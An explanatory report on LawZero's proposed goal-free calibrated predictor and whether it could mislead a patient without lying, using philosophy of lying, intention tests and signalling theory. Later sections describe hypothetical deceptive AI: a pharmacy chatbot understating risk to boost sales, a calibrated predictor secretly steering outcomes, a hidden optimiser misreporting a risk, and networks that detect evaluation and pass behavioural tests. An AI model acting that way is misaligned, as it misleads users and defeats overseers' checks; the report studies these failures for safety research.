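# Can an AI predictor with no goals and calibrated probabilities mislead its users without lying?

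## What is a goal-free calibrated predictor?

A goal-free calibrated predictor is a proposed AI system that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. "Goal-free" means that the system's outputs do not depend on the effects they would have. "Calibrated" means, roughly, that statements it gives a 30% probability turn out to be true about 30% of the time. The idea interests AI safety researchers because today's chatbots learn partly by imitating people and partly from human approval, and both can teach a system to flatter or deceive. A goal-free predictor would have no goal that flattery or deception could serve. One detailed proposal is Scientist AI, from LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025.

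A predictor with no motive to deceive can still leave users with false beliefs, even when its answers are accurate. In a hypothetical case, a patient about to start a drug asks for the chance of a serious side effect within a year, and the predictor answers 2%. The evidence supports this number, and about two in every hundred patients who get this answer do have the side effect. The patient concludes that it can't happen to someone like them, and assumes that no safer drug exists because the predictor didn't mention one. But the side effect does happen to people like this patient, and a second drug treats the same illness with a 0.5% risk, which the predictor left out because nobody asked about it.

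### From a statement to a number

LawZero calls the central component of its design the Predictor. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives a simple example in which the Predictor receives the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and outputs a probability of 0.05. The patient's question would first have to become a statement like this, such as "this patient will have a serious side effect within a year of starting the drug", with the patient's age, dose and other illnesses supplied as context. The scaffold, the ordinary code around the Predictor, selects which statements to give it.

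The number that comes out is an estimate of a posterior, meaning the probability of a statement after a starting probability has taken the available evidence into account. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, write the target like this:

Q(y | x) ≈ Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Here y is the statement, x is the context, P₀ is the starting probability (the "prior"), and Dₙ is a dataset of n records. Pₙ is the exact posterior, which nobody can compute except for small questions, and Q is the trained network's approximation to it.

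In a simplified version of the drug case, suppose the drug harms either 1% or 5% of such patients in a year, and the two rates are initially considered equally likely. Trial results then arrive that are three times as probable if the true rate is 1% as they are if it is 5%. Bayes' rule raises the probability of the 1% rate to three quarters and lowers that of the 5% rate to one quarter, so the probability of harm for the next patient is 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 5% = 2%. Neither hypothesis has a rate of 2%, because the prediction is an average of the two rates, weighted by how probable each is given the evidence.

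A real Predictor would have far too many hypotheses to add up. It can instead return a quick estimate directly, or use a second trained component, the Explainer, which proposes a few relevant statements (say, that the drug builds up in people with weak kidneys). The Predictor assigns probabilities to those statements, and the system averages over them. The system can also release the statements with the number, as a kind of worked reasoning. The deployer, the person or organisation that puts the system into use, therefore chooses whether the patient sees that reasoning or only "2%".

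Much of the available information about a drug comes from people's statements, including those of its sellers. LawZero's approach is to record these statements as evidence, not as truth. If a manufacturer states in a leaflet that its drug is safe, the dataset would record that the manufacturer made this statement, with its date and source. The Predictor then has to estimate the probability that the drug is safe. Only direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven results enter the dataset as facts. When asked a factual question, the Predictor should therefore give its own estimate, whereas a system trained to imitate text might give the answer a typical doctor or advertiser would write.

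In the last step, the scaffold either releases the number or withholds it and returns the symbol "noprediction". It withholds the number when a check called the guardrail predicts that releasing it would raise the chance of some specified harm too much. So "goal-free" describes the Predictor, not the whole system. Bengio and colleagues call the guardrailed version "intentionally consequence-sensitive", and they accept that a scaffold could turn the Predictor into part of an agent. They aim to keep any goals in code that people can read and audit.

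### Why it would have no goals

A system trained only to be accurate might still learn to influence the events it predicts. LawZero gives the example of a footballer playing for Brazil at the World Cup who also has to forecast the result. The player could reliably be right by forecasting a loss and then throwing the game. Engineers would reward the same behavior if they scored a predictor on how accurate its forecasts proved after release.

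LawZero's remedy is consequence-invariant training, which never rewards or selects a predictor for what its answers cause. The rule covers the training objective, how each step updates the network, and the choice among saved versions of it. The dataset stays fixed throughout a training run. If patients who saw "2%" later thanked their clinic, or stopped the drug and got worse, those outcomes could not affect that run and could only become ordinary records in a larger dataset for a future Predictor. The Predictor may still forecast the effects of its own answers when asked, since those effects are part of the world it models.

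The formal version of the property relies on symmetry. If two futures share the same past and have equal prior probability, a consequence-invariant predictor must treat them alike, so it cannot favor the one that somebody might prefer. Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact posterior behaves this way. They concede that a partly trained network almost certainly will not, because its errors can be asymmetric. They therefore apply the requirement to the training process rather than to every network produced along the way.

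The rule that removes the incentive to flatter also removes any training pressure to be understood, which is a disadvantage for the patient. A chatbot that learns from approval gets some signal, however unreliable, about whether people found its answers clear, but the Predictor gets none. It also keeps no memory between queries, so if the patient comes back with a question that plainly rests on a misunderstanding, the Predictor can take that into account only if the scaffold includes the earlier exchange in the context.

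### What LawZero means by "honest"

Bengio and colleagues define "honest" as "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic". They mean that the prior, the class of models and the data determine the output, and that preferences about the answer's effects play no part. A predictor can be honest in this sense and still be wrong. In the toy calculation, 2% was the honest answer given the evidence, even if the drug actually harms 5% of patients.

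That definition covers only how the output is produced, so a Predictor could satisfy it perfectly even if every patient misread every number. Honesty in the ordinary sense requires more, since most people would expect an honest doctor who noticed the patient's mistake to correct it.

The summary published with Bengio's (2025) recorded talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, reads, "It may withhold knowledge, but it won't lie." In the transcript, Bengio claims only that the system "does not lie" when it states with high confidence that something is true or false, and adds that this holds in the limit, as data and computing power grow. Bengio also says that in the worst case the system has worked out things that it "doesn't tell us".

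LawZero's promise does not obviously cover the patient's 2% figure, because nothing yet settles whether this patient will have the side effect. Bengio instead applies the promise to a statement about the probability. "The posterior probability of a serious side effect is between 1% and 3%" is definitely true or definitely false given the data, even though the side effect itself is uncertain. On the traditional definition, a lie is a statement the speaker believes is false, made so that the hearer will believe it. Even if LawZero keeps its promise in full and the patient hears no lie, the patient is still wrong about the risk and the alternatives.

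### Calibration

A predictor is calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives probability p, a share p turn out true. Checking this takes a long record of forecasts. The invented record below compares two predictors that gave the same spread of probabilities.

| Probability reported | Number of statements | True for predictor A | True for predictor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,000 | 20 (2%) | 60 (6%) |
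| 30% | 200 | 60 (30%) | 70 (35%) |
| 90% | 50 | 45 (90%) | 38 (76%) |

Predictor A is calibrated, while Predictor B is overconfident. B's low probabilities are too low and its high ones are too high, so a patient given a 2% risk would belong to a group whose actual risk is 6%. Actual records are never as neat as A's. In 1,000 independent cases with a true probability of 2%, chance alone would usually produce between about 11 and 29 events.

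One patient's outcome is almost no evidence of whether the 2% was right, because even a calibrated predictor will give 2% to some patients who go on to have the side effect. Calling a single probability "correct" therefore means either that it matches the posterior or that it belongs to a series in which the predicted events happen at the stated rate. A probability can meet the first standard but not the second, since a posterior built on a bad prior or thin data may fit the world poorly, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. The drug example assumes that the Predictor meets both. Even then, calibration is a modest achievement, because a forecaster who gave every patient the group's average risk could also be calibrated.

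### What the safety argument covers

LawZero's formal argument addresses one danger, that training might produce a Predictor with hidden goals. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the chance of a specified harm beyond a set limit. They prove, under stated assumptions, that training will produce a dangerous Predictor with probability at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors, before training, in any group of networks that score similarly on the training objective. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. Nobody can compute either quantity in practice, and the argument that they are small is informal.

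The argument, roughly, is that the harms in question need many wrong answers that all lean the same way. For example, if the Predictor were a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, serious harm on a large scale might require it to misjudge 100 critical turns of conversation with each of 100 users. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given error of that kind, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of minus 20,000. This figure is only an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. The patient's trouble, however, came from a single accurate answer, and a bound on rare, coordinated patterns of error does not cover what people conclude from correct numbers.

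The paper acknowledges limits to its argument. The argument does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate harmful use of an honest Predictor, hostile queries, agents built on top of the Predictor, or groups of Predictors that interact. It also does not settle whether the data contain enough information to recognise a given hazard. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee". The patient's case fits none of the exclusions neatly, because the Predictor made no mistake and nobody misused it.

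### How much of it exists

As of late 2026, LawZero has published a design for the Predictor but not a finished Predictor. In March, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) described the work as "currently underway", with much still to do, in a non-technical overview called *The Scientist AI*. The July paper sets out requirements for turning raw text into attributed records but gives no completed algorithm. It also rules out starting from an existing language model, except in experiments meant to test the approach, so the Predictor has to be trained from scratch.

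Later that month LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components at scale. Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, found a staff of roughly 40 and no settled view of what the product would be. In late November LawZero's *Research* page still described what LawZero expects from the Scientist AI, and the experiments it reported used existing language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a promotional book excerpt from the same month, gives 2027 as the target for demonstrating the first working products. For now, any statement about how the Predictor treats a patient is an inference from the design.

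LawZero plans to use the system first to monitor other AI systems and block actions that look too risky, not to answer medical questions. Answering the public's questions is a plausible longer-term use. Fornasiere and colleagues think a safe public interface is feasible, and their sample queries include whether a drug will effectively treat a lung disease. They suggest that two restrictions may be enough. Users could ask only factual questions, not what an agent, such as an expert chemist, would do. A second copy of the system would filter out queries that broke this rule, along with any whose answers seemed likely to cause significant harm. The patient's question would pass both restrictions, but neither covers how to present the 2%.

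## Can it lie or deceive if deception requires intent?

On the traditional definitions, an honest Predictor that answers "2%" doesn't lie to the patient, since it reports its own estimate, and doesn't deceive them, since it has no intention that they believe anything. The argument about lying is stronger because it holds even if lying requires no intention to deceive, as some philosophers think. Both arguments assume that the Predictor matches the exact posterior, which a trained network might not do.

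### The conditions for a lie

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) divides the traditional definition of lying into four conditions. The speaker must make a statement (the statement condition), believe it to be false (untruthfulness), address it to another person (addressee), and intend that person to believe it (intention).

The Predictor most clearly fails the untruthfulness condition, which requires a speaker to believe that their statement is false, whether or not it is. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the comrade is somewhere else, so he has lied, even though the comrade happens to be there. By the same logic, a Predictor that reports a 2% risk when the drug harms 5% of patients is wrong but isn't lying, as long as 2% is its estimate. People disagree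 about whether a neural network believes anything, but the only thing in LawZero's design that could count as a belief about the patient's risk is the Predictor's estimate, which is the number it outputs.

Some philosophers define lying more broadly. Thomas Carson thinks it is enough that the speaker doesn't believe the statement, or believes it is probably false. Seana Shiffrin holds that people lie if they assert something without qualification when they have no view on whether it is true. A bare "2%" isn't a lie under either view, because a probability is already a qualified claim. But a deployer could remove that qualification. Bengio and colleagues describe using the Predictor as a "confidence classifier", which returns True when the probability is close to 1, False when it is close to 0, and Unknown otherwise. With a cut-off at 5%, the classifier would return False for "this patient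 will have a serious side effect" if the probability were 2%. A clinic that turned this into "you will not have a serious side effect" would be much closer to lying than one that showed the number.

In odd cases, the released number can also contradict the Predictor's own estimate. Suppose that patients who read a risk of 5% or more ask for extra monitoring, which cuts their risk to 1%. Patients who read a lower number don't, and their risk is 6%. No number stays right once patients have read it. Bengio and colleagues suggest that in such cases the scaffold can release the number closest to being right, which here is just under 5%. A patient would then read "4.9%", although the Predictor estimates a 6% risk for patients who have read that number. This meets the untruthfulness condition for lying, so any argument that it isn't a lie has to rest on the other three conditions. The deployer could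 avoid the problem by withholding the number or by explaining to the patient how monitoring changes it.

The patient's belief that no safer drug exists raises a different issue, because the Predictor never mentioned other drugs. The traditional definition of lying requires a statement, so nobody can lie by leaving something out. Silence counts as a statement only when people have agreed in advance on what it means. In *People v. Meza* (1987), a California court found a prospective juror guilty of perjury for not raising his hand when questioned, because everyone present took that as a "no". The scaffold returns the symbol "noprediction" when it withholds an answer. If a clinic told patients to read that symbol as "nothing to worry about", it would become a statement, and often a false one.

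The addressee condition requires a liar to address someone they take to be a person who can understand them. The Predictor returns a number for a statement and a context, and the scaffold determines where the number goes. The same 2% might appear on the patient's screen, feed the guardrail's check, or become one step in a longer calculation. Unless the context describes the reader, the Predictor has no information about whether a person will see its answer. The deployer does have addressees, because the traditional definition allows for lying to a general audience, as in a television commercial.

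Many philosophers now reject the remaining condition, that a liar must intend to deceive. Carson gives the example of a student who tells a dean that he didn't cheat. The dean already knows that he did, but punishes only students who confess. The student doesn't expect or intend the dean to believe him, yet it seems natural to say that he is lying. Carson, Jennifer Saul, Roy Sorensen, Don Fallis and Andreas Stokke all define lying without an intention to deceive. If they are right, the Predictor could lie even though it has no intentions. The defence has to be that it reports what it estimates, so the self-defeating 4.9% deserves close attention even though it is rare.

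### Can a machine state anything?

Of the four conditions, the statement condition is the most disputed when the speaker is a machine. On a commonly accepted definition from Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, a person who states something intends the hearer to realise that they are using the words in a standard sense. If stating requires that intention, the Predictor can't state anything, so it can't lie, whatever number it gives.

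Many philosophers would accept this. *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (Freiman and Miller 2020) reports that the standard view is that only people can assert or testify. Elizabeth Fricker points out that nobody counts a thermometer as testifying to the temperature, or tree rings as testifying to the age of the tree. But Fricker also discusses airport announcements made by an automated voice, which are harder to classify. A traveller who finds out that the voice is artificial has no less reason to believe the departure time, since the announcement still passes on something that is known. The Predictor's answer resembles the announcement in using conventional symbols to answer a question, but it resembles the thermometer reading in that no person worked out the 2% beforehand for the machine to pass on.

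Ernest Sosa takes nearly the opposite view. He holds that people learn from testimony as they learn from instruments, by relying on something that regularly indicates the truth. On this view, the difference between a claim and a reading matters little. Freiman and Miller reply that people say many false things, and that instruments aren't naturally reliable either. Even atomic clocks drift apart, so the International Bureau of Weights and Measures averages several of them and recalibrates those that stray. Likewise, a patient can reasonably trust the Predictor's 2% only if somebody has checked a long record of its forecasts.

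Freiman and Miller propose that machines "quasi-assert", meaning that their outputs can work like assertions but differ from human assertion in four ways. Machine assertion isn't playful or imaginative, it follows a script for a limited context, it goes wrong in different ways, and it doesn't come from a being with moral worth. The point about scripts is dated, and it wouldn't fit a Predictor that accepts statements on any subject. The point about errors fits better. The Predictor calculates as if its context were true, so if a nurse types a dose with the decimal point in the wrong place, the answer will be about a patient on that dose, whereas a pharmacist would probably query it.

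According to *AI Assertion* (Butlin and Viebahn, 2025), an entity can assert only if its outputs have the function of describing and the agents it deals with can sanction it. The Predictor should meet the first requirement easily, because its training aims only at accuracy. It seems to fail the second because of LawZero's main safety measure, consequence-invariant training, which ensures that nobody's reaction to an answer can reward or penalise the Predictor. The Predictor also keeps no memory of complaints. If Butlin and Viebahn are right, the consequence invariance meant to keep the Predictor honest also prevents it from asserting anything.

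A person may still be asserting something through the predictor. Butlin and Viebahn also discuss "proxy assertions", which people make by using an AI system to produce the words. A hospital that displays the 2% as its own risk estimate plausibly asserts that the risk is 2%. Sparrow and Flenady (2025) go further in *The Testimony Gap*, arguing that machines' "assertions" can justify a belief only if one or more people accept responsibility for them. The hospital presumably believes the number, so it isn't lying even if it counts as the speaker.

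The dispute over whether chatbots can make assertions is unlikely to end soon. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, think the idea deserves to be taken seriously but faces weighty objections. Marsili, in the colloquium talk *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, suggests that machine utterances satisfy some accounts of assertion better than others, which would explain why people's intuitions conflict. The patient's case doesn't depend on the outcome. The Predictor's "2%" isn't a lie either way, because it is truthful if the Predictor can make statements and isn't a statement if it can't.

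### Deception needs less than a lie, except for intention

On the traditional definition, to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. This doesn't require a statement, an untruth or an addressee. People deceive by packing a bag for a holiday they won't take, or by wearing a police uniform they aren't entitled to. So reporting its own estimate keeps the Predictor from lying, but it doesn't rule out deception. "Deceive" is also a success verb, so an attempt that fools nobody isn't deception, although a lie that nobody believes is still a lie.

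The patient's case fits every part of this definition except intention. The patient falsely believes that the side effect can't happen to someone like them and that there is no safer drug, and the answer "2%" helped cause both beliefs. If the Predictor's estimates count as beliefs, it also believes that the patient is wrong, because it would presumably return a number close to 1 if asked whether any drug for the illness has a lower risk.

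Carson's weaker version of the definition doesn't change this result, because it still requires the deceiver to cause the false belief intentionally. It does drop the requirement that the deceiver believe the claim is false, as long as he doesn't believe it is true. This change could matter for a Predictor with no firm estimate either way. Suppose Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but persuades Gertrude that it is, and the bridge turns out to be dangerous. Carson would say that Michael has deceived her.

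Other versions of the definition also cover letting a false belief continue or preventing a true one. The patient counts as deceived only under the version that does not require intention.

| Version of "deceive" | What the deceiver does | Does "2%" deceive the patient? |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Intentionally causes a false belief that they know or believe to be false | No |
| Carson's weaker version | Intentionally causes a false belief that they don't believe to be true | No |
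| Version with omissions | Intentionally causes or allows a false belief, or the loss or lack of a true one | No |
| Chisholm and Feehan's version | Causes or allows any of these, with or without intention | Yes |

### "Lewis and the Christians"

The closest human parallel to the patient's case is an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Steffi correctly believes that there is a talk on Friday about the philosopher David Lewis and the Christians. She tells Paul, "There is a talk on Lewis and the Christians on Friday." Paul assumes she means C. S. Lewis, the author of the Narnia books. Steffi's statement is true, but it leads Paul to a false belief.

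This would be inadvertent deception, if it is deception at all. The entry contrasts it with mistaken deception, in which the speaker is wrong too, as when Steffi wrongly thinks there is no philosophy talk on Friday and tells Paul so. A Predictor could do either. If limited trial data lead it to report 2% when the true rate is 5%, and the patient believes it, the Predictor has passed on its own error, as Steffi did, and better data would fix the problem. Better data would not help in the case this report has been following, where the 2% is right and the patient draws the wrong conclusion from it, as Paul did in the earlier example.

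Philosophers disagree about what to call such cases. Demos, Fuller, Chisholm and Feehan, Adler, and Gert accept that people can deceive inadvertently or mistakenly. Linsky, van Horne, Barnes, Carson, Saul, and Faulkner say that deceiving is always intentional. Carson uses "mislead" for causing a false belief with or without intention, so he would say that Steffi misled Paul but didn't deceive him, and he could say the same of the Predictor and the patient.

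The parallel is imperfect in two ways. Steffi intended Paul to believe that there was a talk on David Lewis, and if she noticed the confusion she could say which Lewis she meant, whereas the Predictor has no intended meaning to clarify. Paul's error also came from an ambiguous name, while the patient drew a wrong inference from "2%", which isn't ambiguous in that way. If anything, the first difference makes the Predictor less likely than Steffi to count as a deceiver, at least for those who think intention matters.

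The argument for requiring intention is that a definition of deception without it covers too much. If deceiving just means causing a false belief, then a white object that looks red under a coloured lamp deceives whoever looks at it. A bus timetable would also seem to deceive a passenger who misreads it. A theory that doesn't require intention needs some other feature to exclude such cases, and some theories use a signal's function or who benefits from it. Those who do require intention still have to explain how to tell whether a machine has any.

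### A test for intention

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that doesn't depend on looking inside a mind. (Francis Rhys Ward also co-wrote LawZero's July paper.) The basic idea is that an agent intends an outcome if it would have no reason to prefer its action once the outcome was guaranteed anyway. Alice waters her plants so that they grow. She wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow without her, so she intends them to grow. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would still want the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy it.

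Formally, an agent that follows policy π intends an outcome if there is an alternative policy π′ such that

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with the outcome fixed as it would be under π]

U is the agent's utility, a measure of how well things go by its own standards, and E is the expected value. Ward and colleagues also require that no smaller set of outcomes satisfy the inequality, so that side effects aren't counted as reasons.

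Suppose an online pharmacy's chatbot scores 1 for each sale and 0 otherwise. It estimates a patient's risk from a drug at 2% but says "0.1%". Of the patients who read "0.1%", 80% buy the drug, compared with 50% of those who read "2%". Patients who read "0.1%" also skip a follow-up blood test. If patients believed the risk was 0.1% whatever the chatbot said, 80% would buy even after the honest answer. Saying "0.1%" would then gain no extra sales, so the chatbot intended the false belief. If patients instead skipped the blood test whatever the chatbot said, only 50% would buy after the honest answer. Saying "0.1%" would still gain sales, so the chatbot didn't intend patients to skip the test. Under Carson's definition, the chatbot therefore deceives patients about the risk.

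The Predictor, by contrast, cannot intend to change the patient's belief if its training objective is treated as its utility. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a chain of causes runs from its decision, through the outcome, to its utility. The training objective is the closest thing to a utility in LawZero's design, and it measures how far the Predictor's answers are from the posterior on a fixed dataset. The Predictor's answer affects what the patient believes, but that belief has no effect on the score.

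This argument treats the training objective as the Predictor's utility, which may be wrong for a real network. Ward and colleagues therefore also give a behavioural test for observers who don't know a system's goals. The test guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system then acts differently. When a user asked GPT-4 whether to chew aspirin for a suspected heart attack, it told them to call an ambulance. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it said yes to the aspirin. On this test, GPT-4 intended that an ambulance be on its way.

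In the patient's case, the test for intent is whether the Predictor would still report 2% if the patient's belief were fixed in advance. A Predictor that meets LawZero's definition of honesty would, because its answer is determined by its prior, data and class of models. It would give the same number to a patient who will think "it can't happen to me" regardless of the
 number shown.

### What the test can get wrong

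A careless tester could fail an honest Predictor. Suppose the tester adds "this patient is certain that the side effect can't happen to them" to the context. The estimate might well rise, but only because the patient's belief is evidence about what will happen, since people who feel safe may skip the blood tests that catch problems early. Ward and colleagues found a similar problem with GPT-4. It translated a French recipe for the explosive C-4, but refused once the user added that they already knew how to make it. The extra sentence may simply have made the request look more dangerous. The test can't confirm this, but it is more likely than the naive reading, which is that GPT-4 had translated the recipe in order to teach the user to make explosives.

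One way around this is to ask about something that readers' beliefs can't affect, such as the share of patients harmed in a finished trial. Bengio and colleagues require that when the Predictor supposes a particular answer has been released, only its estimates of future events may change. An honest Predictor should therefore give the same figure for the trial whatever its readers go on to believe. For questions about the future, the tester would have to check whether the answer moved by more than the evidence justified, which requires some independent idea of the right answer.

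The test also gives an awkward result for the scaffold. Suppose a hospital lists "the patient stops taking a life-saving drug" as a harm, and the scaffold withholds the 2% figure because the guardrail predicts that showing it would make this harm too likely. If the patient were certain to remain ignorant of the risk either way, releasing the number would do no harm and the scaffold would release it. So on Ward and colleagues' test, the scaffold intentionally keeps the patient ignorant to prevent the harm.

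This is deception under versions of the definition that include preventing a true belief. A good objection to those versions is that keeping someone ignorant doesn't by itself give them a false belief. For example, not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from thinking that it is Riga. A patient who sees "noprediction" at least knows that an answer is missing. Still, the Predictor has no intent and so doesn't deceive, but that doesn't automatically mean the same is true of the system that contains it.

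### Where a trained network could fail

The exact posterior has no goals, but nobody can compute it for questions like the patient's. LawZero would deploy an approximation, and training can produce goals that nobody chose. Ward and colleagues discuss an agent trained to play CoinRun, a video game where the aim is to collect a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and carried on to the end. Training had rewarded the agent for collecting coins, but by the behavioural test for intent, it never intended to get one.

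A predictor's hidden goal could also be hard to detect from its accuracy. Bengio and colleagues imagine a number that moves one step left or right at a time. If the predictor announces a probability between 25% and 75% that the next step will be to the right, that becomes the actual probability, so every forecast in that range is correct. A predictor with a hidden preference for 10 could announce 75% whenever the number was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above. It would push the number towards 10 and remain perfectly calibrated.

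LawZero's symmetry condition rules this out. Left and right are mirror images in the example, so the probabilities announced at 5 and −5 must add up to 100%, but the steering predictor would announce 75% at both. The condition wouldn't rule out a predictor that steered towards zero, since zero is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They also say the amount of protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has, which they don't analyse.

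Most failures of a trained approximation would be less sinister. A network that understates the risk for older patients because it saw too few of them has made a mistake, and its patients are misled as Paul was when Steffi got the day's programme wrong. It might also fail the behavioural test by accident, if it had picked up a spurious link between phrases about a patient's beliefs and the patient's risk. Ward and colleagues warn that their behavioural definition can attribute intentions to a very broad range of systems, and that it fits better the more closely a system resembles a rational agent. A changed answer is therefore a reason to investigate, but doesn't prove that the network intended anything.

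The serious case is an optimiser hidden in the network's weights that gives coherent explanations while shifting the answers that affect its goal. Bengio and colleagues argue that such networks should be extremely rare, but they accept that they have only partly solved the problem of getting a network to report everything it has worked out. If the network internally estimated a 5% risk but reported 2% so that the patient would take the drug, it would meet both the untruthfulness and intention conditions. It would have deceived the patient on every definition in the table, and anyone who thinks machines can make statements to people should also say it lied.

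The behavioural test is meant to expose this kind of network, but it has practical limits. Testers can't try every combination of outcomes that might be the real reason for an answer, and they need a correct picture of what causes what. Bengio and colleagues say their symmetry condition is difficult to check from the outside. They also note that current AI systems can sometimes detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour. A network with a hidden goal that recognised the test could give the same answer in both versions and pass.

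## Can it deceive if deception does not require intent?

Many biologists and some philosophers think deception doesn't need an intention, so they won't be persuaded by the earlier argument that the Predictor hasn't deceived its patient because it has no intentions. Most of them require instead either that the sender benefit from misleading the receiver or that misleading the receiver be part of the reason the signal exists. A Predictor trained as LawZero proposes wouldn't deceive on these accounts either, because its training doesn't depend on how people read its answers, but the product that a company builds around it might.

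### Fireflies and misplaced keys

Male *Photinus* fireflies flash as they fly, and a female on the ground flashes back if she is ready to mate. Females of another genus, *Photuris*, imitate the reply and eat the males that come down. Biologists treat this as a core example of deception, though a firefly surely has no intentions about what another firefly believes.

Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, argue that a good definition of deception should cover both fireflies and people. One practical reason they give is that it can be hard to tell whether an animal means to mislead, as when some capuchin monkeys give false alarm calls that distract stronger monkeys from food. Intent is at least as hard to identify in a neural network, so a definition that doesn't require it would be useful there too.

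Simply deleting the intention requirement makes the definition of deception too broad. The philosopher Alfred Mele once told his son that the son's keys were on Mele's desk. Mele believed this, but it was false. Mele thinks he deceived his son, because one dictionary sense of "deceive" is to cause someone to believe something false. Chisholm and Feehan's broadest definition also counts this as deception. Wehofsits (2023), in *The relationship between self-deception and other-deception*, agrees that everyday speech has this broad sense, which would cover a joke that somebody takes literally.

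One objection to the broadest definition is that it also makes optical illusions and accidents deceptive, as with the coloured lamp and the misread bus timetable. Krstić (2025), in *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception*, holds that deception is never an accident or a mistake, which rules out Mele's keys example. Artiga and Paternotte also say that any definition should separate deception from error. The broadest definition does count the Predictor as a deceiver, but only in a sense that applies to almost anything people learn from.

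### Misinformation that benefits the sender

In the book *Signals* (2010), the philosopher Brian Skyrms replaces intention with benefit. Skyrms starts by measuring how much information a signal m carries about a state of the world q:

information = log₂ [P(q | m) / P(q)]

A signal carries one bit of information in favour of a state if it doubles that state's probability, and minus one bit if it halves it. A signal carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of some other state. It is deceptive if the sender systematically sends such misinformation and doing so benefits the sender and harms the receiver.

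Misinformation in this sense is very common. Suppose the drug harms 4% of the people who take it, and the Predictor, which has more details about this patient, answers 2%. That answer moves the probability in the right direction for 98 of every 100 patients who receive it, but in the wrong direction for the two who will have the side effect, so it misinforms those two. Any calibrated forecaster will misinform some people in this way, because unlikely things sometimes happen. Whether the forecaster deceives them therefore depends on the benefit condition.

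The patient's own mistake is harder to fit into this scheme. Birch (2019) explains in *Altruistic Deception* that Skyrms's probabilities are objective probabilities given the signals received, not degrees of belief, which lets the theory apply to creatures without beliefs. But the objective probability of harm, given the answer "2%", is 2% however the patient interprets it. The theory can account for the misreading only if it uses the patient's own probabilities, under which the false claim "there is no risk to me" has become more probable.

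In *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, Fallis and Lewis accept Skyrms's general approach but think this test for misinformation is too easy to meet. Suppose a ball is hidden under one of three cups, and you turn over the third and find nothing. Your probability that the ball is under the first cup rises from a third to a half. If the ball is under the second, you have become more confident in something false, yet nobody would say the empty cup had misled you. Fallis and Lewis propose that a signal misleads only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall.

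Once male fireflies have adapted to the presence of predators, they learn from a flash only that the meadow isn't empty. The odds of a mate versus a predator stay the same, so the flash makes the males' probabilities more accurate. Fallis and Lewis therefore accept that the predator's flash is sneaky but not deceptive. Birch counts this against their account, since biologists regard the case as a clear example of deception.

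Birch also points out that measures of accuracy can disagree, as they easily could for the patient. Suppose the patient expected a 10% risk, read "2%", and now thinks the risk is zero. The Brier score penalises a forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome (1 if the harm occurs, 0 if it doesn't). Across patients with a true risk of 2%, the average penalty is 0.026 for believing 10% and 0.020 for believing zero, so the patient's forecast has improved by this measure. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to something that then happens, so by that measure the forecast has become much worse.

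The benefit condition gives a clearer answer. Fallis and Lewis explain why benefit can replace intention: if a sender gains from misleading, something reinforces the misleading signal, so the receiver's error is not accidental. A *Photuris* female, for example, eats the males she attracts. The Predictor gains nothing when a patient thinks "it can't happen to me", because patients' reactions don't affect its training score.

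However, the sender's benefit has to help explain why the signal persists, and benefit in Skyrms's sense may not. Skyrms compares what the sender gets with what it would get if the receiver knew the truth. Fallis and Lewis describe a game in which the sender gets 4 points from a misleading signal and would have got nothing if the receiver had known the truth, so it benefits in Skyrms's sense. But the sender's signals in that situation earn 4.5 points on average, so selection would gradually make the misleading one rarer.

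### When a fair arrangement counts as deceptive

The opposite objection is that benefit-based accounts count some cooperative signalling as deceptive. In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez uses one of Skyrms's own games, which Fallis and Lewis turn into a story about mating. A female signals which of three equally common types she is, and the male chooses where to mate. The first number in each cell is the female's payoff and the second is the male's.

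| Type of female | Dry land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Terrestrial and amphibious females do best on the beach, but males do slightly better elsewhere. In one compromise, terrestrial females signal "beach" 70% of the time and "land" otherwise, amphibious females signal "beach" 30% of the time and "water" otherwise, aquatic females always signal "water", and males follow the signals. Females then average about 7.3 and males about 9.3. Each average is exactly halfway between the best and worst that sex could get from any arrangement in which neither sex can gain without the other losing.

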